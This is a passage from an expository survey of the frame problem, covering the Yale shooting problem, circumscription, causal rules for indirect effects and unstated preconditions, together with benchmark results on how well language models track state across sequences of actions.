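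The calculation also assumes that the model updates the state one action at a time. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models internally process descriptions of objects being put somewhere, moved and removed. They found that the models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating the state step by step. The models handled removals with a kind of global tag that suppresses the removed object, and the researchers could predict various errors from this tag. The calculation therefore better describes a model that writes out the whole state after every action, while "accuracy per step" is only a convenient summary for a model that answers immediately.

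### Properties that no action can change

Some facts in a planning domain, which Handa and colleagues call *static properties*, never change. In Visitall, for example, the robot's actions don't affect which squares of the grid are connected. A question about a static property should be as easy after 19 actions as after one, because the answer is in the description of the starting state.

On true/false questions, however, they found that accuracy on static properties fell as the sequences got longer, while accuracy on fluents that actions can change directly held steady.

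| Model | Static properties: 1 action | 19 actions | Directly changeable fluents: 1 action | 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 68% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the benchmark | 89% | 97% | 96% | 84% |

Handa and colleagues suggest that models overlook static properties in long sequences because these properties don't appear in any action's effects. They compare this to the needle-in-a-haystack problem, where a model has to retrieve one detail from a long text.

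The evidence for the decline is fairly weak. The standard errors of the static scores for the three untrained models are between six and nine points, so the 12-point drops of the two Llama models could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's two-point drop means little. Still, all three scores fell, which is some evidence of a real decline. The smaller Llama model showed the reverse pattern after training on similar questions, so the decline isn't inevitable in such models. Perhaps the training taught it that properties such as connections never change and that it could look them up.

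The proposed explanation combines two possible causes, the length of the text and the lack of any mention of the property, and experiments could separate them. To test length, one could replace most of the actions with the same amount of unrelated text. If accuracy on static properties fell just as much, the actions themselves would not be the cause. To test mention, one could write "the robot moves to the next square, which is connected to this one" in some of the actions. If models then did better on the connections mentioned, this would support the idea that they overlook facts that the descriptions of actions don't mention.

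Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a similar length control in *When Context Changes*, a study of a different problem. They repeatedly assigned new values to a variable among unrelated lines, then asked for the current value. In control prompts of the same length, the variable never received a new value, much like a static property. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered every 320-line control prompt correctly, but made mistakes when there were 64 old values. Length alone is therefore probably not enough to explain the static-property result. It might still matter when the text is harder to interpret, since finding a value on one line is easier than judging an English statement about a grid.

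### Old values in long logs

When models in these experiments answered incorrectly, they usually gave an old value of the right variable. The small model Qwen2.5 7B did this in 331 of 333 failures. Guo and colleagues could often still recover the current value from the model's internal state with a simple classifier, so the model had not lost the update. But more of its attention went to the old values when it produced the answer.

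Much newer models also make mistakes if the history is long and complicated enough. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items around 16 slots, and asked what was in a particular slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18, although in nine of Opus 4.8's failures the answer reached the output limit. When the prompt gave the final state, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

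The models could have handled individual operations well and still received these scores. A score of 9 out of 40 would correspond to about 99.93% accuracy per operation if every operation mattered and any error made the answer wrong. The actual rate may be lower, since many operations do not affect the slot in question.

### Spurious changes and missed updates

A single accuracy score combines facts that should have changed with facts that should not have. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) partly separated the two by sorting moves in text games into those that change the game state and those that don't. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that, on this kind of test, GPT-4 predicted the next state correctly in 51.6% of the changed cases and 73.9% of the unchanged ones, so it got about a quarter wrong even when the state should have stayed the same.

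Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap in *EnvSimBench*. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 commands to simulated software systems, such as blocking dates in a booking calendar. Each model received the current data, the command and the program code that carries it out, and had to list every addition, modification and deletion without reasoning at length first. The models got the resulting state right at least 97.5% of the time when a command should change nothing, but between 0% and 4% of the time when it should change five fields.

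The answer format explains part of this contrast. The models listed only changes, so anything they left out counted as unchanged, as it does under PDDL's rule for computing the next state. A model that always gave an empty list would score 100% on commands that change nothing, and many of the models did give empty lists when a command should have changed five or more fields. The high scores show that models rarely listed a change when there was none, but not that they would copy out a whole state without errors.

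Most of the failures that Liu and colleagues describe are missed updates. When a command should have made at least three changes and a model got the state wrong, it left out 68% to 79% of the new records, depending on the model. But 23% to 28% of these failures involved a value that was impossible to predict, such as the time on the system's clock when the program runs. For example, one command checks a one-time password and updates five fields, including a timestamp. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. The scores of 0% to 4% therefore understate how well the models predict changes.

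A correct answer about an unchanged fact doesn't prove that a model followed the actions. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding people to a puzzle about changing positions didn't make it harder, possibly because a random question was then more likely to be about two people whose relative positions hadn't changed. A model could answer such a question from the starting state.

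*Grid-Bench* (2026) deals with both difficulties. Models return the values of the cells in a grid after a series of events, so copying errors can show up, and the benchmark scores cells that should change separately from those that should end as they began. It also compares the models with a program that copies the starting grid, which gets many individual cells right but never produces a completely correct final grid. After one event, different models tended to make different kinds of error. After 64 events, much of the information that should have stayed the same was still correct, but most incorrect grids had errors in both groups of cells, so better updating alone would not have corrected them.

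### A frame problem test about relevance

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) uses "frame problem" in the broader philosophical sense of knowing what is relevant. Oka asked 13 models to act as a city guide for a visitor who wants to go to the library. The prompt listed ten circumstances, including a broken-down car, a building close to collapse, delayed trains and mimosas in bloom, and the models had to decide which ones affected the route and which they could ignore. Oka then told them that the path near a café had closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

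Each model answered five times without seeing any worked examples. Oka's scoring gives up to ten points for each of six qualities, including selecting relevant information, adaptability and clarity. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while the open models, all of them small, varied more. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the ability to handle the problem.

These scores don't measure persistence. The prompt includes no map, so no single route is correct, and a program can't compute the right answer as it can for a planning domain. The model must revise its plan when the path closes, but it can do this well without stating which other facts remain true. One could test persistence in the same scene by asking the model whether the mimosas are still in bloom after the path closes.

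## The Yale shooting problem and persistence over time

The experiments in the previous section measured how often language models keep a fact that should stay the same. In the 1980s, logicians couldn't find a satisfactory way to write this inertia as a general rule. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that the obvious formulation fails on a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Any reader expects the person to die, but this doesn't follow from the axioms. Logicians call the example the Yale shooting problem because both researchers worked at Yale. The victim has no name in their paper, but later authors usually call him Fred and often make him a turkey.

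### Four axioms and a gun

Hanks and McDermott wrote the story in the situation calculus. In the axioms below, T(f, s) means that fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and do(e, s) is again the situation that results from event *e*. The new element, ab(f, e, s), means that *f* is *abnormal* with respect to *e* in *s*, that is, the event makes the fact stop being true.

1. T(alive, S0). Fred is alive at the start.
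2. T(loaded, do(load, s)). After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. T(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ T(dead, do(shoot, s)). If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, and he is dead afterwards.
4. T(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → T(f, do(e, s)). A true fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

McCarthy had proposed axiom 4 to replace the long list of frame axioms. We can use it only if we know that a fact is *not* abnormal, which the axioms never state. McCarthy's answer was circumscription, the method from the rowboat example, which assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it to be.

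To apply this, we consider every course of events that satisfies the four axioms. Logicians call each one a "model" of the axioms, which is unrelated to a language model. A course of events is *minimal* if no other has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. A conclusion follows from the circumscribed axioms only if it is true in every minimal course of events.

The story has four situations: S0 at the start, S1 after loading, S2 after waiting and S3 after shooting. None of the axioms are about waiting, so the wait should change nothing.

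### How the gun unloads itself

We get the expected ending by working forward from the start. Assume that loading the gun is normal with respect to Fred's being alive. Then he is still alive in S1 by axiom 4, and the gun is loaded by axiom 2. Assume next that waiting is normal with respect to both facts. Then Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded in S2. Shooting the loaded gun kills Fred, so by axiom 3 the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.

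Working backward from the end gives a different result. If we assume that shooting is normal with respect to Fred's being alive in S2, the gun cannot be loaded in S2, because axiom 3 would then contradict the assumption. But the gun was loaded in S1. By axiom 4, a fact can stop being true only if the event is abnormal with respect to it, so the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. Fred survives the shot because the gun is no longer loaded.

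| Situation | Fred dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| S0, start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | ab(alive, shoot, S2) | ab(loaded, wait, S1) |

Each version has one abnormality among the events of the story, the fewest possible. If the gun is loaded in S2, the shot is abnormal, and if it isn't, the wait is abnormal. Neither abnormality includes the other, so both versions are minimal. The circumscribed axioms therefore imply that Fred is alive up to S2, but after the shot they imply only that he is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two versions in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic, so the problem isn't specific to circumscription.

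Logicians already knew that default rules could conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, the rules don't settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. Leaving that question open seems reasonable. The shooting story was more troubling because it contains only one default rule, and people have no doubt about the answer.

### Preferring later changes

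In the version where the gun unloads itself, the abnormality comes earlier, during the wait. One repair is therefore to assume normality at earlier times first, so that changes happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott call this *chronological minimality*, a term they credit to Yoav Shoham.

Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence*, also from 1986, turned the idea into an exact rule for comparing two courses of events. The rule compares them at the first moment when they differ in which facts stop being true. It selects one course if every fact that stops being true in it at that moment also stops being true in the other, and the other loses further facts as well. In the shooting story, the two versions first differ during the wait. The gun stops being loaded in one, while nothing stops being true in the version where Fred dies, so the rule selects that version.

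Hanks and McDermott doubted that such repairs could save the original project. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general device that would produce the right conclusions by itself, but with the repairs, someone first had to work out which conclusions were right and then find an ordering that produced them. They also pointed out that the preference for late changes isn't always sensible. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to assume the gun is no longer loaded.

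Kautz gave a counterexample to the rule in the same paper. Someone parks a car and later looks out of the office window to find it gone. Under the rule, changes happen as late as possible, so the car must have vanished just before the owner looked. But a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after the owner parked it. Kautz concluded that persistence requires a richer theory of causation. Preferring later changes often works because causes come before their effects, but the order of events doesn't show what caused them.

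The rule does even worse on a story that *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) calls the "murder mystery". This time nobody knows whether the gun was loaded at the start. Someone shoots at Fred and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. The natural conclusion is that the gun was loaded. But Fred dies later if the gun was empty and he dropped dead during the wait, so the rule selects that explanation.

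### Requiring a cause for every change

Another repair is to rule out changes without a cause. *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (Lifschitz, 1987) does this by adding axioms about which actions cause which changes. It applies the method to the shooting story, where the gun can't become unloaded during the wait because waiting doesn't cause that change.

Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, shows how far this idea can be taken in ordinary logic, without defaults. The method has two parts. *Explanation closure*, which resembles Reiter's completeness assumption, lists every possible cause of a given change, so a gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its chamber. *Action closure* is the assumption that the list of relevant actions in the story is complete. In Schubert's version, Joe loads the gun between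 times 4 and 6, fires it between times 10 and 12, and does nothing else.

The proof that Fred dies starts at time 6, when the gun is loaded. It could be unloaded at time 10 only if Joe had fired it, unloaded it or spun its chamber in between. He did none of these, so the gun is still loaded. Fred is also still alive at time 10, because only a shot from a loaded gun or a chopped neck could have killed him, and neither happened. Joe then fires, and Fred is dead at time 12.

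This also gives a sensible answer about a stolen car. In Schubert's version, the owner leaves the car in a garage on two successive nights, and it is gone the following evening. The car can disappear only during a night in the garage, and it never comes back. It must therefore have disappeared on one of the two nights, but the premises don't determine which. In the murder mystery, the only possible cause of death is a shot from a loaded gun, so the gun must have been loaded.

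Schubert also discusses a story by Erik Sandewall in which the turkey may be deaf. If it can hear, it hides when Joe loads the gun, and the shot misses. The right conclusion is that the turkey either is deaf and dies or can hear and survives. Preferring later changes means putting off the change from visible to hidden for as long as possible, which leads to the unjustified conclusion that the turkey is deaf. Requiring changes to have causes leaves both possibilities open.

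The drawback is that someone has to supply the two complete lists. Schubert concedes that the list of causes needs revision when the world being described becomes more realistic. In a simple world, a wall changes colour only if someone paints or wallpapers it, but in a more realistic one, tiling and decay also count. Schubert replies that statements about effects are just as fragile, since painting a wall fails if the paint has dried out, yet people usually use them anyway.

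The list of actions usually comes from the person telling the story, who would have mentioned it if Joe had unloaded the gun before firing. Schubert shows how much depends on this convention by adding a sentence saying that another action either did or did not take place between loading and firing. The sentence is true whatever happens, but it makes a reader doubt that the gun was still loaded. Schubert therefore separates working out what a narrator has conveyed from working out what follows from it, and leaves the first task out of the logic. A language model that receives the story in English has to do both tasks.

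### Questions for a language model

A language model's answer that Fred dies is weak evidence that it can reason about persistence, because researchers have written about the story for forty years and the model may have learned the answer from their texts. Much of this literature is about the version in which Fred survives, so a model that recognises the puzzle might instead reply that the outcome is uncertain. Even a model that had never seen the puzzle would probably find it easy, because guns in ordinary stories don't unload themselves. The hard part for logicians was writing down the rule for what stays the same, which a language model doesn't have to do.

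Changing the story makes it more informative, especially if the right answer changes too. The following variants include several of Schubert's.

| Story | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia fills a jug with water, waits a minute and empties it over a burning candle. | The candle is out. | Nothing removed the water during the wait. |
| Joe loads the gun, takes the bullets out while he waits, and pulls the trigger. | Fred is alive. | An event in the story unloaded the gun. |
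| Joe loads the gun, drinks a glass of water while he waits, and shoots. | Fred is dead. | Drinking water doesn't unload a gun. |
| Joe puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber and pulls the trigger. | It is impossible to tell. | The bullet may or may not be in the firing position. |
| Joe loads the gun, leaves it on a table for an hour, comes back and shoots. | Fred is probably dead. | Someone could have unloaded the gun, but nothing suggests it. |
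| Joe loads the gun, waits and shoots, but Fred is still alive. Why? | The gun was probably no longer loaded. | A shot from a loaded gun would have killed him. |
| Joe shoots and then waits, and Fred is dead. Was the gun loaded? | Yes. | Nothing else in the story could have killed him. |
| A car stands in a garage for two nights and is gone when the owner next looks. When did it disappear? | It is impossible to tell. | A thief could have come on either night. |

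The jug and the candle have the same structure as the gun and Fred, but a model is less likely to have seen this version. If it answers correctly about Fred and incorrectly about the candle, it probably recalled the original.

The three stories about the bullets, the glass of water and the revolver should be used together. A model that always predicts Fred's death gets only the glass of water story right, and one that always answers "impossible to tell" gets only the revolver story right. A model that has learned to treat any extra event as a trick gets the glass of water story wrong.

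Grading is harder when Joe leaves the gun on the table. A strict answer key might accept only "dead" or only "impossible to tell", although a careful person would give an answer in between. It would be fairer to ask how likely Fred is to be dead, and to compare the answer with the one for a story in which Joe holds the gun throughout. The probability should be somewhat lower if Joe leaves the gun unattended, and lower still if he leaves it for ten years.

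Once we know the surprising outcome, that Fred survived, the only version that fits Hanks and McDermott's axioms is the one they wanted to exclude. In English there are other good explanations, such as a missed shot or a faulty bullet, because a real shooting depends on more conditions than the axioms include. A grader should accept these too, but not an answer that contradicts the story, such as one stating that Joe never loaded the gun.

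To work out whether the gun was loaded before the shot, the model has to reason backward from the result. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call this *postdiction*, as opposed to prediction. It means finding every earlier state from which the action could have led to the observed result. If Fred was alive before the shot and the gun was unloaded, he would still be alive afterward. He is dead, so the gun must have been loaded.

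### What researchers have tried

No controlled study seems to have tested current language models on the shooting story or variants of it. The closest direct question is in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023). Arkoudas told GPT-4 that a woman called Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 am and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 pm, and died at 11 pm, then asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 acknowledged that the two readings showed she was alive at those times, but replied that it was impossible to say definitively without more information about her condition at noon.

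This question doesn't require a default assumption. People don't come back to life, so someone who is alive at 7 pm was also alive at noon. The same inference would fail for a loaded gun, which someone could have unloaded and reloaded in the meantime. GPT-4's answer was therefore an error of deduction. But this was one exchange with a model that is now more than three years old, and it doesn't show how current models would answer. Arkoudas also noted that GPT-4 itself might answer differently another time.

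Other studies use similar scenarios to test something else. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024), which presents a prompting method, includes a puzzle about a revolver with five bullets in six chambers. Your opponent spins the chambers and fires at himself, but no bullet comes out. The question is whether he should spin again before firing at you. He should, because the only empty chamber has been used and the next one certainly contains a bullet. With the paper's method, GPT-4o's answer got full marks. The puzzle requires keeping track of the gun's state, but its main difficulty is probability.

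*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which persistence is essential, but a solver handles it instead of the language model. In one story, John is carrying a football, picks up an apple and a baseball as he moves around, and finally drops the football, which leaves him carrying the apple and the baseball. Llama 3.3 70B translates the sentences into logical facts, and a separate program learns which events start or end the carrying. The solver then applies inertia to work out what John is still carrying at each moment. A correct answer shows that the translation and the learned rules worked, but not whether Llama would have kept track of the apple without the solver.

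*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) examines whether models keep applying a period established earlier in a conversation to later questions. If a conversation is about 1995, for example, a question about who leads a country should still refer to 1995. The models often answered about the present day unless the user repeated the period, even when the correct historical answer was available. These errors involve an assumption shared by the speakers rather than the effects of an action, so they don't show how the same models would reason about whether a loaded gun stays loaded.

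A fact has to become true before it can persist. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) compares finished events, such as "Lena ran downstairs", with unfinished ones, such as "Lena was running downstairs", in 16 short stories. The models were much less accurate than people at judging whether the result of an unfinished event held. Adding or removing the surrounding story also changed their answers, but in no consistent direction. A useful variant of the shooting story would say that Joe *was loading* the gun when the telephone rang, so that a reader couldn't assume it was loaded when he fired.

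## Indirect effects and rules that link facts

Requiring a cause for every change kept the gun loaded in the shooting story. Indirect effects also need this requirement. When the hand lifts A off B, B becomes clear, even if the description of lifting doesn't include this. The logic has to allow that change and still rule out every other unlisted one. Such changes come from state constraints, which exclude certain combinations of facts. But a constraint doesn't determine which fact will change when an action would otherwise produce an excluded combination.

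### The suitcase with two latches

The computer scientist Fangzhen Lin illustrated this in 1995 with a suitcase that has two latches and a spring. The spring opens the suitcase as soon as both latches are up. At the start, latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Someone then raises latch 1, and anyone would expect the suitcase to open.

The obvious constraint is that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up:

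up(1) ∧ up(2) → open

The only direct effect of the action is that latch 1 is up. This leaves four candidates for the next state.

| Latch 2 | Suitcase | Does the constraint allow it? | Changes besides latch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | closed | no | none |
| up | open | yes | the suitcase opens |
| down | closed | yes | latch 2 snaps shut |
| down | open | yes | both of these |

Inertia keeps changes to a minimum, so it rules out the last row, which has two extra changes where either alone would have been enough. But the two middle rows have one extra change each, so inertia allows both, and latch 2 can snap shut by itself, much as the gun unloaded itself. Preferring later changes doesn't help here, because both changes would happen at the same moment.

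The constraint can't distinguish these two outcomes because an implication is equivalent to its contrapositive. In classical logic, "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" means the same as "if latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, latch 2 is down", even though only the first sentence describes how the spring works.

One option is the method that works for "clear", which applies inertia only to the basic fluents and then computes the derived ones. It needs a full definition, such as "the suitcase is open if and only if both latches are up". This gives the right answer when someone raises latch 1. But if someone then presses a latch down again, the definition implies that the suitcase closes, whereas a real one would stay open.

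*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) distinguishes between *basic* and *defined* fluents. A basic fluent persists by inertia, although rules can also change it. A defined fluent has no inertia, so its value must follow from the rules in every state. Whether the suitcase is open has to be a basic fluent. "Clear" can be a defined fluent, since a block stops being clear as soon as something is on it.

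### Rules that work in one direction

Logicians therefore write the mechanism as a causal rule, which works in one direction only. *Answer Set Programming Modulo Theories and Reasoning about Continuous Changes* (2025) uses the form *caused F if G*, meaning that F has a cause whenever G holds. The rule for the suitcase is:

caused open if up(1) ∧ up(2)

The contrapositive doesn't follow from this rule. To make latch 2 drop whenever latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, an author would have to add a separate rule.

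A longer form, *caused F if G after H*, links two successive states. *Action Language BC+* (2025) uses it to describe direct effects. The form can also express inertia. For example, "caused up(2) if up(2) after up(2)" means that latch 2 has a cause for being up if it was up before and still is.

To find the next state, we can test each candidate. One standard definition accepts a candidate s′ only if it satisfies this equation:

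s′ = Cl(E ∪ (s ∩ s′))

Here a state includes negative facts, such as "latch 1 is not up". E is the set of direct effects, and s ∩ s′ contains the facts that hold both before and after the action. Cl adds everything that the causal rules produce from these. Each fact in the new state must therefore be a direct effect, have persisted or be produced by the causal rules.

In the candidate where the suitcase opens, latch 1 is up as a direct effect and latch 2 stays up. The rule adds that the suitcase is open, which completes the state, so the candidate passes. In the candidate where latch 2 snaps shut, latch 1 is up as a direct effect and the suitcase stays closed. No rule applies, so nothing accounts for latch 2 being down, and the candidate fails.

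Causal rules also help when people act at the same time. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues mention a glass of water on a table that people can lift from the left or right side. If a description lists spilled water as an effect of lifting the left side, it needs an exception for when someone lifts the right side at the same moment. A rule that the water spills whenever one side is higher than the other needs no such exception.

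### When a constraint makes an action impossible

Sometimes no state can result from an action. *Metatheory of actions* (Herzig and Varzinczak, 2018) uses the constraint that a walking turkey must be alive. Shooting a walking turkey with a loaded gun kills it, so it also stops walking, which is an ordinary indirect effect. Teasing a turkey makes it walk. In plain logic, teasing a dead turkey therefore brings it back to life, because it must be alive to walk.

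Herzig and Varzinczak avoid this by listing which facts each action can influence. Teasing can make the turkey walk but can't bring it back to life. Teasing a dead turkey would leave it both dead and walking, which the constraint forbids, so the action is impossible.

A causal rule gives the same results if it runs from death to not walking:

caused ¬walking if ¬alive

After the shot, the rule produces the fact that the turkey isn't walking. After the teasing, no candidate passes the test, because nothing has caused the turkey to be alive, and if it is still dead, the rule contradicts the direct effect of teasing. The same rule therefore adds an indirect effect to shooting and a precondition to teasing.

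Preconditions of this kind are easy to overlook. Suppose an author adds the statement that one can always tease the turkey. Teasing a dead turkey would have to lead to some state, but no such state exists. The description therefore implies that the turkey can never be dead, although it contains no contradiction. Herzig and Varzinczak argue that statements about actions shouldn't introduce new constraints on the world in this way, and they give algorithms that check for such constraints.

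Often we can distinguish an indirect effect from a precondition only by knowing the mechanism. Consider a machine with a hatch and two keys, where the hatch must be open whenever both keys are turned, a constraint of the same form as the one for the suitcase. If the keys operate a motor that opens the hatch, opening is an indirect effect of turning the second key. If the keys are a safety lock, the second key won't turn until somebody has opened the hatch by hand. To describe the safety lock, an author would leave out the causal rule and just forbid states in which both keys are turned and the hatch is closed. Turning the second key while the hatch is closed then leads to no acceptable state.

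Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, handle broken constraints differently. In their system, an action adds and deletes stored facts, and a reasoning program works out what else follows. They prove that the indirect effects are exactly what the updated facts entail. If an update contradicts the constraints, the system reports the contradiction and doesn't repair it. If someone raised latch 1 of the suitcase, the system would conclude that the suitcase is open if it had stored only the latch positions, but it would report a contradiction if it had also stored that the suitcase is closed.

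A laboratory example shows how planning can depend on indirect effects. People may enter only if they are cleared, but no action directly clears anyone. Being cleared means being trained and having a pass. Only qualified people can take the training, and being certified makes a person qualified. A planner has to work backward through both rules to find the plan: certify the person, train them, issue a pass and let them in.

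An English sentence often leaves these choices open. "The suitcase is open when both latches are up" could describe a mechanism, a definition or a safety requirement. People use what they know about suitcases to decide which is meant, and a language model has to do the same unless the prompt explains the mechanism.

### How planning domains avoid indirect effects

Designers of planning domains often choose their fluents so that few indirect effects remain. For example, in the English description of Depots that *ProRAC* gives its models, a crate stops having a location as soon as a hoist lifts it. A crate in a truck therefore has no location that would have to change when the truck drives away.

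Even this careful description leaves some effects unstated. The only listed effect of driving a truck from one place to another is that the truck is at the new place, so a model has to infer that the truck is no longer at the old one. The listed effect of loading a crate is that the crate is in the truck. If the truck was empty before, the model has to infer that it no longer is.

Some versions of PDDL also allow rules for derived facts. *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that actions can't add or remove these facts directly. Suppose block A is "above" block B if A is on B, or on a third block that is above B. Taking the top block off a tower of three changes two "above" facts, but taking it off a tower of ten changes nine. One short rule covers both cases, but a fixed list of effects can't. In general, removing all such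 rules from a planning problem makes either its description or its plans grow faster than any polynomial.

### The ramification questions in ActionReasoningBench

Handa and colleagues asked a separate set of questions about the versions of their domains that contain such rules. Besides derived fluents such as "clear", these domains have self-derived fluents, which depend on other instances of the same fluent. For example, a truck that is now at depot 0 can't still be at depot 1. The dependencies are up to four levels deep.

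A question about indirect effects can require following a chain of facts, such as from "on" to "clear" to "stable". A block is stable if it is clear and on the table. In the three-block world, the hand unstacks A from B and then stacks it on C.

| Fluent | Start | After unstacking A | After stacking A on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| on(A, B) | true | false | false |
| on(A, C) | false | false | true |
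| clear(B) | false | true | true |
| clear(C) | true | true | false |
| stable(B) | false | true | true |
| stable(C) | true | true | false |

Block C stops being stable even though it never moves. To predict this, a model has to infer "C is not clear" from "A is on C", and then infer "C is not stable". An error at any step usually makes the later inferences wrong too. The model also has to keep B's stability unchanged during the last action.

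When the models had to write free-form answers, GPT-4o scored 0% and o1-preview scored 18.4%. Both did far better on true/false questions, where guessing helps.

### Seven correct answers out of 38

The free-answer scores come from a small sample. The standard error of a score is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of n questions answered correctly. The published standard error for o1-preview's score is a little over six percentage points, which implies about 38 questions. Seven correct answers out of 38 is 18.4%.

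With only 38 questions, o1-preview's true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 33%. GPT-4o's score doesn't show that it couldn't solve such questions, because a model with a true accuracy of 5% would get all 38 wrong about one time in seven.

The difference between the two models is harder to explain by chance. On seven questions, exactly one model answered correctly, and it was the same model every time. If the models were equally good, that would happen only about one time in 64.

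### Memory or strict scoring

Handa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o failed because it recalled the original versions of the domains instead of applying the new rules. This is plausible, since Blocksworld and the other domains have appeared in published papers and code for decades.

But a model could often have reached the right answer from memory. Unstacking A from B makes B clear in both versions of Blocksworld, so a model that ignored the new rule would still be right about B. It would be wrong only where the rewriting changed the outcome or added a fluent, such as "stable".

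Recalling the old domain might therefore cause just one or two omissions in a long answer, which would lead to a score of zero only under strict scoring. Strict scoring could also produce a zero when the model doesn't recall the old domain at all. If a correct answer must contain 18 facts, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, its whole answer will be correct only 1.8% of the time. It then has about a 50% chance of getting none of 38 questions right. A model that gets 91% of the facts right will give a completely correct answer about 18% of the time. A moderate difference in accuracy per fact could thus explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

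The higher true/false scores fit this explanation, because those questions don't require a model to produce a complete list. But a model could also answer many of them from memory of the original domains. Scoring questions about old and new fluents separately would help tell the two explanations apart. If GPT-4o did well on "clear" but no better than guessing on "stable", memory would be the more likely cause. If it did equally well on both, the zero would mostly reflect the scoring.

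Partial credit would also help, as it did for ACPBench Hard. Researchers could also disguise the familiar names while keeping the rules, as in PlanBench. If a model had relied on memory, its errors should then no longer match the original domain.

*ProRAC* found wrong labels among the ordinary questions, which is another reason for doubt. If the ramification questions contain similar mistakes, some correct answers were counted as errors.

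### Newer models

These scores are from 2024. Current models would probably do much better, but newer results for this set of questions are hard to find. The later tests in *ProRAC* used the ordinary questions.

When Liu and colleagues tested the newer models on changes to stored data, they gave the models the program code that makes those changes. This meant the models mainly had to follow explicit instructions, which is a different task from deriving an unlisted change from a general constraint.

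The questions about "clear" and "stable" also don't test the problem that troubled logicians, because definitions make it obvious which fact depends on which. The suitcase and the hatch with a safety lock would be a better test. A prompt could explain each mechanism and then ask what happens when someone tries to raise the second latch or turn the second key. Raising the latch opens the suitcase, but the second key won't turn. A model would get the hatch wrong if it expected every action to succeed, and the suitcase wrong if it treated every constraint as an obstacle.

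## Unstated preconditions that models miss

If a prompt explains that a key turns only when a hatch is open, a model has to check whether the hatch is open. Executability questions in planning benchmarks work the same way, because the benchmark already lists the conditions. Everyday requests leave most conditions out, so a model has to identify them before it can check them.

### Checking a condition and thinking of one

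*PaCo* (Qasemi, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early dataset that tests both skills. Crowd workers were given 3,000 everyday statements, such as "a net is used for catching fish", and asked what would make each one possible or impossible. After poor answers were removed, about 12,400 conditions remained, of which 6,600 enable a statement and 5,800 prevent it. For example, a net won't catch fish if it has a large hole or if its owner is in downtown Los Angeles.

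The dataset has three tasks: judging whether a given condition permits or rules out a statement, picking the right condition from four, and writing a condition. Before training on the dataset, the models of the time scored between 0.34 and 0.48 on the first task, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. After training, the best model reached 0.94, while a human scored 0.99. Models could make stranger mistakes on the writing task. When Qasemi and colleagues asked GPT-2 to complete a sentence about when people can drink water from a glass, it continued that the water "is acidic, not fresh".

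Current models would probably do much better on these tasks. But even in the writing task, the question "when is this impossible?" is a hint that there is an obstacle to look for, which a model doesn't get when someone asks for help with an errand.

### Assuming that nothing prevents the action

McCarthy wrote the default rule from the rowboat example, that an action works unless something prevents it, like this for moving blocks:

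∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

If nothing prevents moving block x onto y in situation s, then x is on y afterwards. The program counts only the obstacles implied by the facts it has taken into account, so its conclusion depends on which facts those are.

Suppose a program is planning to move A onto C, and its memory contains the fact that A is glued to the table and a rule that glue prevents moves. If the program includes both among the relevant facts, they imply an obstacle, and it doesn't conclude that the move will work. If it leaves them out, it wrongly concludes that the move will work, even though both were in its memory. The logic doesn't select the relevant facts. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion depends on this selection, and he expected programs to need special rules of thumb for deciding which assumptions to make and when to withdraw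 them.

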